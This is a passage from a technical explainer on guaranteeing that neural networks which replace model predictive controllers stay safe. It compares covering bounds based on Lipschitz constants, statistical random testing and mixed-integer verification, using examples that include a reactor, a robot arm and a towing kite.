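5. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on these solutions and checked that it met both limits. Its largest sample error was 0.0014, and its Lipschitz constant was at most 3.4999.

They then simulated both controllers from 100 new starting states, some near the edges of the region, for 160 steps each, which gave the 16,000 evaluations mentioned in the previous section. The two sets of trajectories stayed close together and inside the estimated region. The MPC took 20.73 ms per step on average and the network 0.59 ms, which is about 35 times faster. Their slowest steps took 86 ms and 1.9 ms. The reactor needs a new input only every 30 seconds, so the MPC was already fast enough, and the example demonstrates the method without showing a need for it. The network does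 need much less storage than a lookup table, because it condenses 6.4 million solutions into 2,305 weights and biases.

With the measured sample error, the bound is 0.0414, of which 0.04 is the allowance for gaps between samples, so fitting the samples even better would hardly reduce it. Planning for the measured sample error of 0.0014, instead of 0.01, would have allowed a coverage radius of 0.0073 and required fewer than half the samples.

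Allowing a larger error saves far more data but requires tighter constraints in the MPC. With ε = 0.1 and the same Lipschitz constants, about 250,000 samples would be enough, but the tightening would remove about 42% of the permitted range of each concentration instead of 25%.

The drone example has only two state variables but still needed 1,231,052 samples, because the coverage radius was only 0.022, which is small compared with the region. The radius was small partly because the MPC law is steep, with an estimated Lipschitz constant of about 20, and the network was allowed a constant of 25. The sample error also took up 2 of the 3 newtons of permitted error. Halving the sample error would have doubled the coverage radius and cut the data to about a quarter.

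### Keeping the network's slope under control

The network's Lipschitz constant, L_NN, is the easier of the two to bound. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to each entry. The matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm. Adding the constant leaves the difference unchanged, and the activation function stretches the difference by at most the function's steepest slope. The product of these factors over all layers is an upper bound on L_NN.

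Alsmeier and colleagues compute this product after every training step. If it exceeds the limit, they multiply each of the m weight matrices by (limit/product)^(1/m), which brings the product back to exactly the limit. The reactor network has four weight matrices and a limit of 3.5, so if a step left the product at 4.2, each matrix would shrink by about 4.5%. Training then continues from the smaller weights.

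The product usually overestimates the true constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. The overestimate is safe but requires more samples. Setting a very low limit doesn't help, because a network whose slope must stay well below 3.15 could not follow the steepest parts of the reactor's MPC law, and the sample error would rise.

### The constant of the reference controller

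The 3.1531 for the MPC is the largest slope at 10,000 points and does not come from a comparable calculation. Apart from small numerical errors, a slope measured between two points cannot exceed the true constant, so any larger error would make the estimate too low, which is the unsafe direction.

More samples improve an estimate of a Lipschitz constant but do not make it an upper bound. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant unless the samples include every point. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes a rule whose estimates converge to the true constant as samples accumulate, but none of its estimates from a finite number of samples is an upper bound.

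Because the network fitted the reactor samples better than planned, the error bound stays below 0.05 as long as the true L_ref is below about 4.6, which is 45% above the estimate. That margin is reassuring if the law has no narrow steep zones. But MPC laws often change slope abruptly where a constraint becomes active, and 10,000 points in four dimensions amount to only ten per axis, so the samples could miss such a zone.

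For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law can in principle be computed exactly. The law is piecewise affine, so the constant is the largest norm of the gain matrix over all regions, but the number of regions makes it difficult to compute. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) proves that computing this constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Even approximating it to within a guaranteed 3% is NP-hard.

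Li and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even with only one state variable. They use a network that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half n times, producing a function with 2ⁿ straight pieces, although the network's depth grows only in proportion to n. They then show that a quadratic program of the kind MPC solves can reproduce any ReLU network, including this one. The calculation becomes efficient if either the number of constraints or the number of decision variables is fixed, so a short horizon may still be manageable.

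However, any overestimate of the constant keeps the covering bound valid, though it requires more data. Doubling the reactor's L_ref, for instance, would raise the number of samples from 6.4 million to about 30 million. For a nonlinear MPC, someone still has to justify that the chosen constant is an overestimate.

The region has the same weakness as the constant. The bound has to hold on the whole set of states where the MPC problem has a solution, because robust MPC theory proves that set invariant. The initial grid had a spacing of 0.02 mol/L, so a state could be 0.02 from the nearest grid point, more than three times the final coverage radius. If the estimate left out some feasible states, there may be no samples near them, and the loop could reach them without breaking any assumption about the plant. None of the 16,000 simulated states lay outside the estimated region, but this doesn't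 prove that no state can.

### Where the reference law is not smooth

The covering bound in the 2025 paper assumes that the MPC law has a single Lipschitz constant over the whole region. Alsmeier and colleagues later relaxed this. They use a theorem from optimisation to show that the MPC law changes smoothly around a state if the solution there meets three conditions:

- The active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality, are independent of one another.
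- Each active constraint really affects the solution, so that removing it would improve the cost.
- The cost curves upwards in every direction that the active constraints leave free.

Such a state has a neighbourhood in which the same constraints stay active and the law has a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof of the covering bound still works if the nearby sample xᵢ lies in the same neighbourhood as x. A small coverage radius does not ensure this, because these neighbourhoods can have any shape and may be thinner than the gaps between samples. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using heuristics to choose a smaller radius.

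The extra condition matters little if the law has kinks but no jumps. A continuous law changes by at most L_ref·δ along the straight line from the sample to x, even if the line crosses several smooth pieces, as long as L_ref bounds the slope on every piece and the line stays in the region. Jumps are a serious problem that no amount of data can fix.

The previous section stated that a continuous network must miss a jump of size J by at least J/2. To prove this, suppose that the reference law tends to p as the state approaches some point x from one side, and to q from the other side, with ‖p − q‖ = J. The network has a single value v at x. By the triangle inequality,

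J = ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖p − v‖ + ‖v − q‖,

so at least one of the two distances is J/2 or more. Suppose it is the distance to p. As the state approaches x from that side, the reference output tends to p and the network's output tends to v, so the error tends to at least J/2.

This also limits what the relaxed theorem can cover. If its conditions hold on both sides of a jump, the error is at most ε arbitrarily close to the jump, so J ≤ 2ε. For the reactor, this allows jumps of up to 0.1, a fifth of the input range. Engineers would probably notice a larger jump during training, because a network with a limited slope cannot fit closely spaced samples on both sides of it. If the law is constant on each side, the network needs a distance of at least (J − 2ε)/L_NN to get from within ε of one value to within ε of the other. With J = 1, ε = 0.05 and L_NN = 3.5, the error exceeds 0.05 across a strip at least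 about 0.26 wide. A steeper network would narrow the strip but need more samples everywhere else.

By the final theorem, the guarantees hold "almost surely", meaning with probability one, if the states violating the three conditions have zero volume, like a line in a plane, and the plant is subject to random disturbances with a continuous distribution. The probability of landing exactly on one of those states is then zero at every step. Without the disturbances, a loop could land on them every time. In the two-step example from the previous section, the reference controller steers the state exactly onto the line where the optimal cost jumps.

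Jumps can also arise when the solver switches between several good solutions. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the data always follow the same solution as the state varies, but in practice the solver's choice may depend on its initial guess. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (2025) replaces the usual network with a diffusion model, which generates actions by random sampling and can therefore represent several separate solutions instead of their average. The covering bound compares two functions of the state, so it does not apply directly to a controller whose output is random.

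Another way to handle jumps is to guarantee that the action is safe rather than close to the reference controller's. In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) store MPC solutions and reuse them at nearby states. They solve the MPC problem with the state limits tightened by a margin m, so every stored action leads to a state at least m inside the real limits. If L_fx is the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to its state, applying the same action at distance r from the stored state changes the next state by at most L_fx·r, so the action is still safe whenever r ≤ m/L_fx.

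In the small example, three stored actions are enough: 0.467 at x = −2/3, 0 at x = 0 and −0.467 at x = 2/3. If the controller always applies the action stored at the nearest of these states, |x| never exceeds 1, although the state doesn't settle at zero. This control law is discontinuous at two points, but the bound still holds because the argument uses only the plant's Lipschitz constant. Likewise, a vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side can apply the action stored for either side.

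The controller that Castellano and colleagues propose takes stored cost into account as well as distance, so it may use a more distant stored state with a lower cost instead of the nearest one. The safety argument therefore applies only if the samples are dense enough to allow for this, or if the controller is restricted to stored states within m/L_fx. Castellano and colleagues also assume that the tightened problem has a solution from every state within the limits. This is false for the car one metre behind a lorry, so in such cases one would first have to find a smaller region where it is true. Their controller is 100 to 1,000 times faster than MPC, but it keeps its data in memory, whereas a network does not need its data after training.

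### Kernels, derivatives and monotonicity

Kernel interpolation replaces the network with a function that passes exactly through the samples and comes with its own error bound. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, build this function from a kernel, which is a bump-shaped function of the distance between two states. If f is the MPC law and h the interpolating function, then

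|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖h‖²).

P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. It is zero at every sample and grows with distance from them. The norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is relative to the kernel. Their algorithm divides the region into cubes, estimates the norm in each and calculates how many samples the cube needs. If the number is too large, it splits the cube and repeats the process. The algorithm therefore takes few samples where the law is flat and many where it is steep, whereas using a single Lipschitz constant for the whole region requires sampling everywhere as densely as in the steepest part.

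They tested the method on a reactor with two state variables, which Hertneck and colleagues had used to test a neural network in 2018. To guarantee an error of at most 0.0051, the algorithm needed 1.56 million samples and 10.3 hours. The neural network had needed about 1.6 million samples and 500 hours, partly because it had to pass a separate random validation. The kernel controller also ran faster, at 44 µs per step compared with 3 ms for the network, though on different hardware. Its largest error over 90,000 test states was 0.0025, about half the guaranteed bound.

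The norm ‖f‖ plays the same role here as L_ref in the covering bound, and it is just as hard to establish. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that finite samples cannot in general give an upper bound on it. Their algorithm computes the interpolating function's norm on two grids, fits an exponential curve to the two values, and uses the curve's limit as the bound. They call this a heuristic that may fail.

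Kinks are also a problem, because any function with one has an infinite norm for the kernel they used. The assumption behind the bound therefore fails wherever the MPC law bends sharply at a constraint. The error may still be small there, as their tests suggest, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Kinks do not rule out a bound based on a Lipschitz constant.

In the worst case, the number of samples needed for kernel interpolation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a plasma device with three state variables, Tokmak and colleagues limited the memory instead of fixing the error in advance. Their approximation used 822,000 samples and 33 MB, and cut the computing time from 507 ms to 96 µs. It stayed within 0.003 of the MPC in the simulated run, but this error bound is not guaranteed.

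Each sample can also supply the slope of the MPC law at that state. Once the MPC problem is solved, finding this slope by differentiating the optimality conditions takes only a system of linear equations. Alsmeier and colleagues (2025) add two penalties to the training objective, one on differences between this slope and the network's and one on large weights. They trained two small networks on 350 states of a simulated pendulum, one with both penalties and one with neither. The network trained with the penalties had a smaller maximum error on the samples, a lower Lipschitz constant, and a closed loop closer to that of the MPC. Since the weight penalty alone would tend to lower the Lipschitz constant, the comparison does not show how much of that reduction came from matching the slopes.

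The covering bound uses this extra information only indirectly, through ε_D and L_NN. A different bound could use it directly. If the two slopes differ by at most g at every sample, and the slope of the error changes by at most M per unit of distance, then the error is at most ε_D + gδ + Mδ²/2. For small δ and g, this can be far below the covering bound, so fewer samples would be enough. But this bound requires establishing another constant, M, which does not exist where the law has a kink.

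The covering argument also applies outside imitation. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use it to prove conditions about a plant whose equations are unknown. Suppose a proof needs h(x) ≤ 0 at every state, where h has Lipschitz constant L. If h is at most μ at the samples and μ + Lδ ≤ 0, the condition holds everywhere. This conclusion is certain when the samples form a grid, but holds only with a stated confidence when they are random. Samari and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant exists on any closed and bounded region where the function is locally Lipschitz, but the test requires knowing its value.

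They also describe methods that replace the Lipschitz constant with known structure, such as monotonicity. Their examples concern monotone plants, but the idea works for controllers too. In the small example, suppose the reference law and the network both decrease as x increases. Between two neighbouring samples, the output of each then lies between its values at those samples. The error is therefore at most ε_D plus the change in the reference law between those samples. With the original 40 samples and no sample error, the bound is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 between samples, without using the slope of either function. A spike like the one at x = 0.9 is impossible because it would make the network's output rise. The designer can build monotonicity into a network, but must still prove it for the reference law, and many MPC laws are not monotone.

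## What random testing can guarantee

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee than the covering bound, but it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and the amount of data it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach for networks that replace MPC.

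### The test

They begin with a robust MPC that tolerates input errors up to ε and train a network to imitate it. They then test the network as follows:

1. Draw a starting state at random from the states where the MPC problem has a solution.
2. Simulate the plant under the network until the state reaches the terminal set, where a backup law with its own proof can take over.
3. Solve the MPC problem at every step as well, and compare the two inputs. The trial passes if they never differ by more than ε.
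4. Repeat with new, independently drawn starting states and record the share of trials that pass.

In a trial that passes, the MPC tolerates every error the network makes, so the MPC's proof applies to that trajectory. Errors at states the trajectory never visits don't matter.

Let s be the true success rate, meaning the probability that a newly drawn starting state gives a passing trial, and let ŝ be the share of p trials that passed. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray above its true mean:

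P(ŝ − s ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2pt²).

The test needs p ≥ ln(1/q)/(2t²) trials to keep this probability below q. An accuracy of one percentage point (t = 0.01) at 99% confidence (q = 0.01) requires 4.605/0.0002, or about 23,000, trials. If 99.9% of them pass, the engineers can conclude with 99% confidence that the true success rate is at least 98.9%. Hertneck and colleagues use a two-sided version of the inequality, which needs about 26,500 trials for the same accuracy and confidence.

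Far fewer trials are enough if none of them fails. A network that fails at least 1% of the time passes 459 trials in a row with probability at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099. So if all 459 trials pass, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials because it also covers success rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

Hertneck and colleagues applied the test in simulation to the two-variable reactor from the previous section, with an MPC horizon of 180 steps and ε = 0.0051. They report that an older method of tightening the constraints, based on Lipschitz constants, would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve. Their own method accounts for how feedback brings neighbouring trajectories together. Of 34,980 trials, 99.87% passed. Subtracting the margin t of 0.87 percentage points gives a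 guaranteed success rate of just over 99%. An exact binomial calculation on the same results would put the failure rate below about 0.2%.

### What the two percentages mean

A guarantee of "99% with 99% confidence" could easily be taken for any of these claims:

- The error is at most ε at 99% of states.
- From 99% of starting states, the error is at most ε at every step of the trajectory.
- The error is at most ε at every state.
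- The network is 99% likely to be safe.

Hertneck and colleagues establish the claim about trajectories. The 99% in that claim is a share of the starting states, weighted by how likely the test was to draw each one. This share is often called the coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage radius.

No number of random trials can establish the uniform error bound, because it is a claim about every state. If each trial checks only whether |x| stays within 1, the network with the narrow spike, which fails from about 0.2% of starting states, has about a 38% chance of passing all 459 trials. If it passed, the conclusion that its failure rate is below 1% would be correct.

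If a test has 99% confidence, a network that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 1% chance of passing it. This does not mean that a network that passes has a 99% chance of meeting the 1% limit. If every network the engineers tested failed slightly more than 1% of the time, every pass would be a mistake.

Repeated testing therefore weakens the guarantee. Suppose the engineers retrain the network whenever it fails the test and then test it again on new trials. If ten versions each fail in slightly more than 1% of trials, the chance that at least one of them passes the test is almost 10%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, each version must pass a test with an error probability of 0.1%, which takes 688 trials instead of 459.

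Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds trials until the network passes, and retrains the network if it hasn't passed after a maximum number of trials. They do not correct for these repeated checks. The result for their reactor probably still holds, because the exact calculation puts the failure rate below 0.25% even if the 1% has to cover a thousand checks.

### From single states to whole trajectories

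Comparing the two controllers once at each of many independently drawn states takes less computation than testing whole trajectories, but it is weak evidence that the error bound will hold throughout a trajectory. If the bound had a 1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, a thousand-step trajectory would have about a 0.004% chance of avoiding every failure.

Real failures are not independent, because each state leads to the next, so the true figure could be much better or worse. Suppose that in the small example the error exceeds ε only where |x| < 0.01, 1% of the interval from −1 to 1. Every trajectory enters this region within seven steps, so the success rate over trajectories is zero. If the error instead exceeds ε only where |x| > 0.99, no trajectory is there after its first step, and 99% of trajectories pass. A test on independent states gives the same result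 in both cases.

Adding up the failure probabilities of all the steps can still give a guarantee for trajectories. To keep the total below 1% over a thousand steps, the failure rate at each step must be below 0.001%. Establishing that takes about 460,000 states without a failure, drawn from the distribution of states that the loop visits. Testing 459 trajectories of a thousand steps needs about the same number of MPC solutions and samples from that distribution automatically.

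### When operating conditions change

The guarantee holds for the distribution from which the engineers drew the trials. An operator who always starts the spike network at x = 0.9 sees it fail every time, although its failure rate in the test was 0.2%. But if no set of starting states is more than ten times as likely in use as it was in the test, a failure rate below 1% in the test stays below 10% in use.

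A network's error can depend heavily on the distribution of states it is tested on. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, trained networks on states from the MPC's trajectories to steer a kite that tows a boat. The mean squared error was 0.0087 on new states from such trajectories, but 0.21 on states drawn evenly from the whole feasible region.

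*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a statistical threshold calibrated under one control policy is not directly valid for the next, because a new policy produces different trajectories. Engineers therefore have to simulate the control loop with the neural network in it, and repeat the simulations if they retrain the network.

An old calibration can fail badly, as an example from power grids shows. Operators check that losing any single line would not overload another, and use a quick approximation to decide which cases don't need a full calculation. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) used past data to set the threshold for skipping a case, so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would cause an overload. When the grid came under more stress,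 the share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of the three test grids. Manoharan proposes running the full calculation on a fresh random sample each time the controller makes a decision. For a replacement network, this would mean continuing to solve the MPC problem at some of the states met in operation.

Another option is to allow for a change in distribution in advance. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) extends finite-sample guarantees to distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Someone still has to decide how large a change to allow for.

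### A robot arm and an impact wrench

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a real KUKA arm that moves its hand to a target position. The network takes the angles and velocities of four joints and the three coordinates of the target, and outputs the joint accelerations.

They changed the pass criterion to allow for an imperfect model. The MPC tolerates a total disturbance up to a fixed limit at each step. They subtract an allowance for model error from that limit, and the network's error must stay within the remainder. They also measure the network's error by its effect on the next state, so an input error that hardly changes the motion adds little to the total. The model error measured on the arm reached 0.06, and they allowed for 0.1.

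Nubert and colleagues trained a network with about 5 million parameters on roughly 50 million MPC solutions. To make learning easier, they left out the external obstacles and kept only the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself. The network still met the criterion at only about 90% of sampled points. The controller acts 25 times a second, so if failures were independent, only 7% of trajectories would get through one second without a failure. They acknowledge that 90% is too low for a high-probability guarantee on whole trajectories.

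On the real arm, the network took about 1 ms to compute an input, 200 times faster than the MPC. The arm responded to a new target within 40 ms, compared with 400 to 800 ms under the MPC. The researchers saw no failures in the reported experiments, except that the commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to measurement noise, amplified by a strong feedback term added to the controller's output. The original MPC never came close to an obstacle in thousands of runs, but those runs are not evidence about the network.

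In a more recent application, the network did pass the test. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) replaced an MPC that took 116 ms per step with a network that takes 0.24 ms. The wrench needs a new command every millisecond. The error stayed below 2% of the output range throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated trajectories. With 99% confidence, the true rate is therefore at least 97.1%, just above the 97% they required.

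This guarantees close imitation but does not establish safety. Benazet and colleagues do not derive the 2% from an error that their MPC provably tolerates, and the MPC itself is allowed to exceed its state limits for a penalty. On the real wrench, the network tracked its target much better than the old speed controller, but the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of 0.2. They attribute this to a difference between the model and the hardware, which the simulated trials could not reveal.

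### Testing the specification directly

A trial can also check directly whether the system meets its specification. The engineers then don't need to solve the MPC problem during the test, and the network can differ from the MPC wherever the difference is harmless. Karg and colleagues did this for a kite that has to stay at least 100 m high. They trained four networks to imitate MPC controllers with safety margins of 0, 2, 4 or 6 m above that limit, and simulated each network in the same 1,388 one-minute runs with random winds, starting states and measurement errors.

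They accepted a network if it broke the limit in at most three runs. By their formula, this establishes a failure rate of at most 2%, with a one-in-a-million chance of error even after allowing for the four networks tested. The network trained without a safety distance broke the limit in 728 runs, and the next one broke it in 8. The networks trained with 4 and 6 m passed, with 3 and 1 such runs. The 4 m version lost only about 1.5% of the average pulling force. They also tested this version with three other distributions of wind, starting states and kite properties, and it never broke the limit in more than three runs. But these distributions covered much the same conditions as the original one.

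A direct test of this kind applies only to the simulated time. In Hertneck and colleagues' test, each trajectory ends in a set where a separate proof covers all later behavior, so the guarantee has no time limit.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, test their networks with random trials during training. They start with a small region of starting states and gradually enlarge it. Whenever a trial breaks a constraint, they add that scenario to the training set and train again. Their networks don't imitate another controller. For a simulated quadrotor, they verified a region 224 times as large as one certified mathematically, but only over a finite time and with a small permitted failure rate.

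### Strengths, and the problem of rare failures

Random testing treats the controller as a black box, so it works even for control laws with jumps. It needs the same number of trials for seven state variables as for one. The network still has to be good enough to pass, and learning can remain difficult in high dimensions, as it did for the robot arm.

The main weakness of random testing is that showing failures are rare takes many trials. Even if every trial passes, 99% confidence requires about 4.6 divided by the permitted failure rate. For one failure in a billion trials, that is 4.6 billion trials, or 146 years on one processor at one second per trial. More processors would shorten this, but the distribution of winds, sensor faults and starting states would also have to be accurate for events that almost never happen. Simulation can miss rare collisions, as it did with ACAS Xu.

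A failure rate that sounds low can be far too high in use. An hour of flight contains sixty one-minute runs, so at a 2% failure rate the kite would drop below its limit about once an hour. The observed rate of 3 in 1,388 would mean a drop about once every eight hours. This may be acceptable for a towing kite, but not for a passenger aircraft. The guarantee also does not limit how far the kite drops in the runs that fail.

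Statistical bounds are better suited to quantities where an occasional bad result does little harm. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety to a separate check that replaces unsuitable network plans with a known safe one, and uses Hoeffding's inequality only to measure performance. From 3,000 simulated runs of a robot arm, it concludes with 95% confidence that the controller uses the network's plan at least 94.3% of the time on average, and that the controller's cost differs from that of the MPC by at most 2.8% on average. Without the check, the networks broke constraints in 0.6% to 7% of runs.

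## Computing the largest difference between the two controllers

Tests at sampled states don't check the states in between. The covering bound extends the results to those states, but it requires a Lipschitz constant for the reference law, which is often only an estimate. For some controllers, an optimiser can instead compute the largest error over the whole region. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, worked out how to do this for networks that replace MPC.

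The method needs both controllers to be piecewise affine. The control laws that explicit MPC tabulates for linear plants have this form, and so do networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The difference between the two controllers is then also piecewise affine, so its largest value lies at a corner of one of the pieces. There are usually too many pieces to list, so the method describes them indirectly with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which uses linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

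### One ReLU as linear constraints

Let a be the input to a ReLU and y = max(0, a) its output, and suppose that a stays between −3 and 1 for every state in the region. The encoding adds a binary variable t, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ t, y ≤ a + 3(1 − t).

If t = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ a. Together with y ≥ a, this gives y = a, which satisfies y ≥ 0 only if a ≥ 0. If t = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ t give y = 0, which satisfies y ≥ a only if a ≤ 0. For example, if a = 0.6, t must be 1 and y must be 0.6. Other units use their own lower and upper bounds on a in place of −3 and 1. A whole network needs one such set of constraints per ReLU.

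The solver first lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxation is easy to solve but less precise. For example, at a = 0.6, it allows any y from 0.6 to 0.9. Because the relaxation only adds possible solutions, its maximum is never below the true maximum.

Tighter bounds on a make the relaxation more precise. If a never falls below −1, the range for y shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8, and if a is never negative, the unit needs no binary variable. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, tighten these bounds before building the MILP, which partly offsets the method's poor scaling.

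### Searching a whole interval

The network with the narrow spike shows how a solver covers a continuous region. Its error is

e(x) = 24·max(0, x − 0.875) − 48·max(0, x − 0.9) + 24·max(0, x − 0.925),

so the MILP has three binary variables. A standard method called branch and bound finds the maximum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 as follows:

1. Relax all three variables. The linear program has a maximum of 4.56, so the error can't be larger than that.
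2. Switch off the unit that turns on at 0.875. This means x ≤ 0.875, so the other units are off as well and the error is zero.
3. Switch the same unit on instead, so that x ≥ 0.875, and recompute the bounds for the other units. The relaxation now has a maximum of 0.96, at x = 0.9. The network's actual error at that state is 0.6.
4. Split this case using the unit that turns on at 0.925. With that unit off, the maximum is 0.6. With it on, the error is zero.

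No remaining case allows an error above 0.6, and the error at x = 0.9 equals 0.6, so the maximum is exactly 0.6. Solving five linear programs reveals a spike in the error that all 40 training samples missed. The loop tolerates an error of only 0.5, so the network fails. The solver also returns the state with the largest error, x = 0.9, which Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding to the training data before retraining.

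A solver that runs out of time still gives a valid upper bound, taken from the cases it hasn't finished. If that bound is below the permitted error, the solver doesn't need to run any longer.

### Encoding the MPC law

The reference law in the spike example had a simple formula, but an MPC law is the solution of an optimisation problem. Finding the largest error therefore seems to require solving one optimisation problem inside another. Fabiani and Goulart avoid this by replacing the MPC problem with its optimality conditions.

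Each constraint in the MPC problem has a slack r, the distance between the plan and the limit, and a multiplier μ, which measures how strongly the limit affects the solution. Neither can be negative, and at least one of them must be zero. All the other conditions are linear. A binary variable σ takes care of the choice between the two:

r ≤ r̄(1 − σ), μ ≤ μ̄σ,

where r̄ and μ̄ are upper bounds on r and μ. With σ = 1 the plan lies exactly on the limit, and with σ = 0 the limit has no effect.

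For example, suppose a controller minimises ½(u + 0.7x)² but must keep u ≥ −0.5. The conditions are μ = u + 0.7x and r = u + 0.5. At x = 1, σ = 0 gives μ = 0 and u = −0.7, which makes r negative. So σ must be 1, which sets r = 0 and gives u = −0.5 and μ = 0.2.

The MPC problem has a unique solution, so at each state only the MPC's own input satisfies these constraints. The solver combines them with the network's constraints, using the same state x in both, and maximises the difference between the two outputs. The result is a uniform error bound that needs neither samples nor a Lipschitz constant. The bound is guaranteed only if r̄ and μ̄ are correct. If μ̄ is too small, the constraints exclude some real states, and the largest error may be at one of them.

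A similar MILP computes the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law exactly. It shifts the state by one unit along each axis while keeping the same constraints active, and the resulting changes in the input give the slope of the piece containing the original state. In six of seven examples from the literature, solving the MILP was faster than listing all the pieces. For a law with 729 pieces, it took about 8 seconds instead of 118. Computing this constant is the NP-hard problem from the discussion of the covering bound, so other cases may take far longer.

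### From the largest error to stability

To turn the error bound into a stability proof, Fabiani and Goulart use the MPC's optimal cost V(x). In the reference loop, the cost at the next state is at most γV(x), with γ < 1. If the network's error is at most ē, it moves the next state by at most s·ē, where s depends on the plant, and raises the cost there by at most L_V·s·ē, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. They prove that the loop respects the state limits and converges to a neighbourhood of the target if

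ē < ζ = (ρ − γ)c/(s·L_V).

Here c is the largest value for which every state with V(x) ≤ c satisfies the limits. Each step outside the neighbourhood is guaranteed to multiply V by at most ρ, a number between γ and 1. A larger ρ allows more error, but the guaranteed convergence is slower.

Exact convergence also requires the error to have a sufficiently small Lipschitz constant near the target, where no constraint is active and the MPC law is linear. If deviations in the reference loop there shrink at least as fast as ςλᵏ, this constant must be below ϑ = −λ ln λ/(s′ς), where s′ is another constant of the plant. The neighbourhood must lie inside this linear region, and the proof also assumes that the error is zero at the target.

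Both limits are stricter than necessary. In the small example, V = 1.4x², γ = 0.25, c = 1.4 and L_V = 2.8, so ζ can't exceed 0.375, although the loop tolerates an error of 0.5. The formula for the slope gives a limit of about 0.35, while the real limit is again 0.5. The conditions also limit the size of the error regardless of its direction. An error of −0.6x violates both, yet it turns the loop into x⁺ = −0.1x, which converges faster than the reference loop.

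Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on chains of two to four masses connected by springs, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. They ran the calculations on a laptop. The neuron counts below include one output neuron per plant input.

| Case | Neurons | Largest error (limit ζ) | Time | Slope of error near target (limit ϑ) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 s | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 s |
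| b | 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 s | 0.02 (0.21) | 1 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 (1.00) | 1,179 s | 1.49 (0.14) | 278 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 825 s | 0.04 (0.12) | 43 s |
| e | 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 s | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 s |
| f | 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 s | 0.80 (0.10) | 1,371 s |

All six networks meet the limit on error size. Case c exceeds the slope limit by a factor of about ten and case f by a factor of about eight, so for these two the theorem guarantees only that the state settles near the target. In simulation, even these two networks raised the total cost by only about 0.001%. Listing the pieces of the MPC law took two minutes in case a and 13 minutes in case b, and did not finish within an hour in the other four.

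The errors in the table are exact, but the limits on their size are approximate because Fabiani and Goulart estimated c and L_V numerically. Each limit is at least 3.5 times the corresponding error, which leaves a margin for inaccuracy in those estimates. Fabiani and Goulart also set ρ to 0.9999, so V is guaranteed to fall by only 0.01% per step outside the neighbourhood.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2023), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cover a wider range of controllers. They compare a candidate that needs little computation with a baseline that is known to be stable but needs much more. The candidate can be a ReLU network, an MPC or the solution of another quadratic program. Their stability conditions again depend on the worst-case error, but they check these conditions with a mixed-integer quadratic program. A separate MILP approximates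 the set of starting states from which the candidate is stable. They apply the method to a power converter, and EPFL provides the code as an open-source Python package.

A quadratic objective suits stability proofs because the cost functions in these proofs are usually quadratic. In the small example, a solver could maximise (0.5x + e(x))² − 0.99x² over the interval. If the maximum is zero, x² falls by at least 1% at every step, which proves exact convergence without separate limits on the error's size and slope. The error −0.6x would pass this test because the objective accounts for the error's direction. However, quadratic objectives are generally harder to maximise than linear ones.

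### Making the network exact near the target

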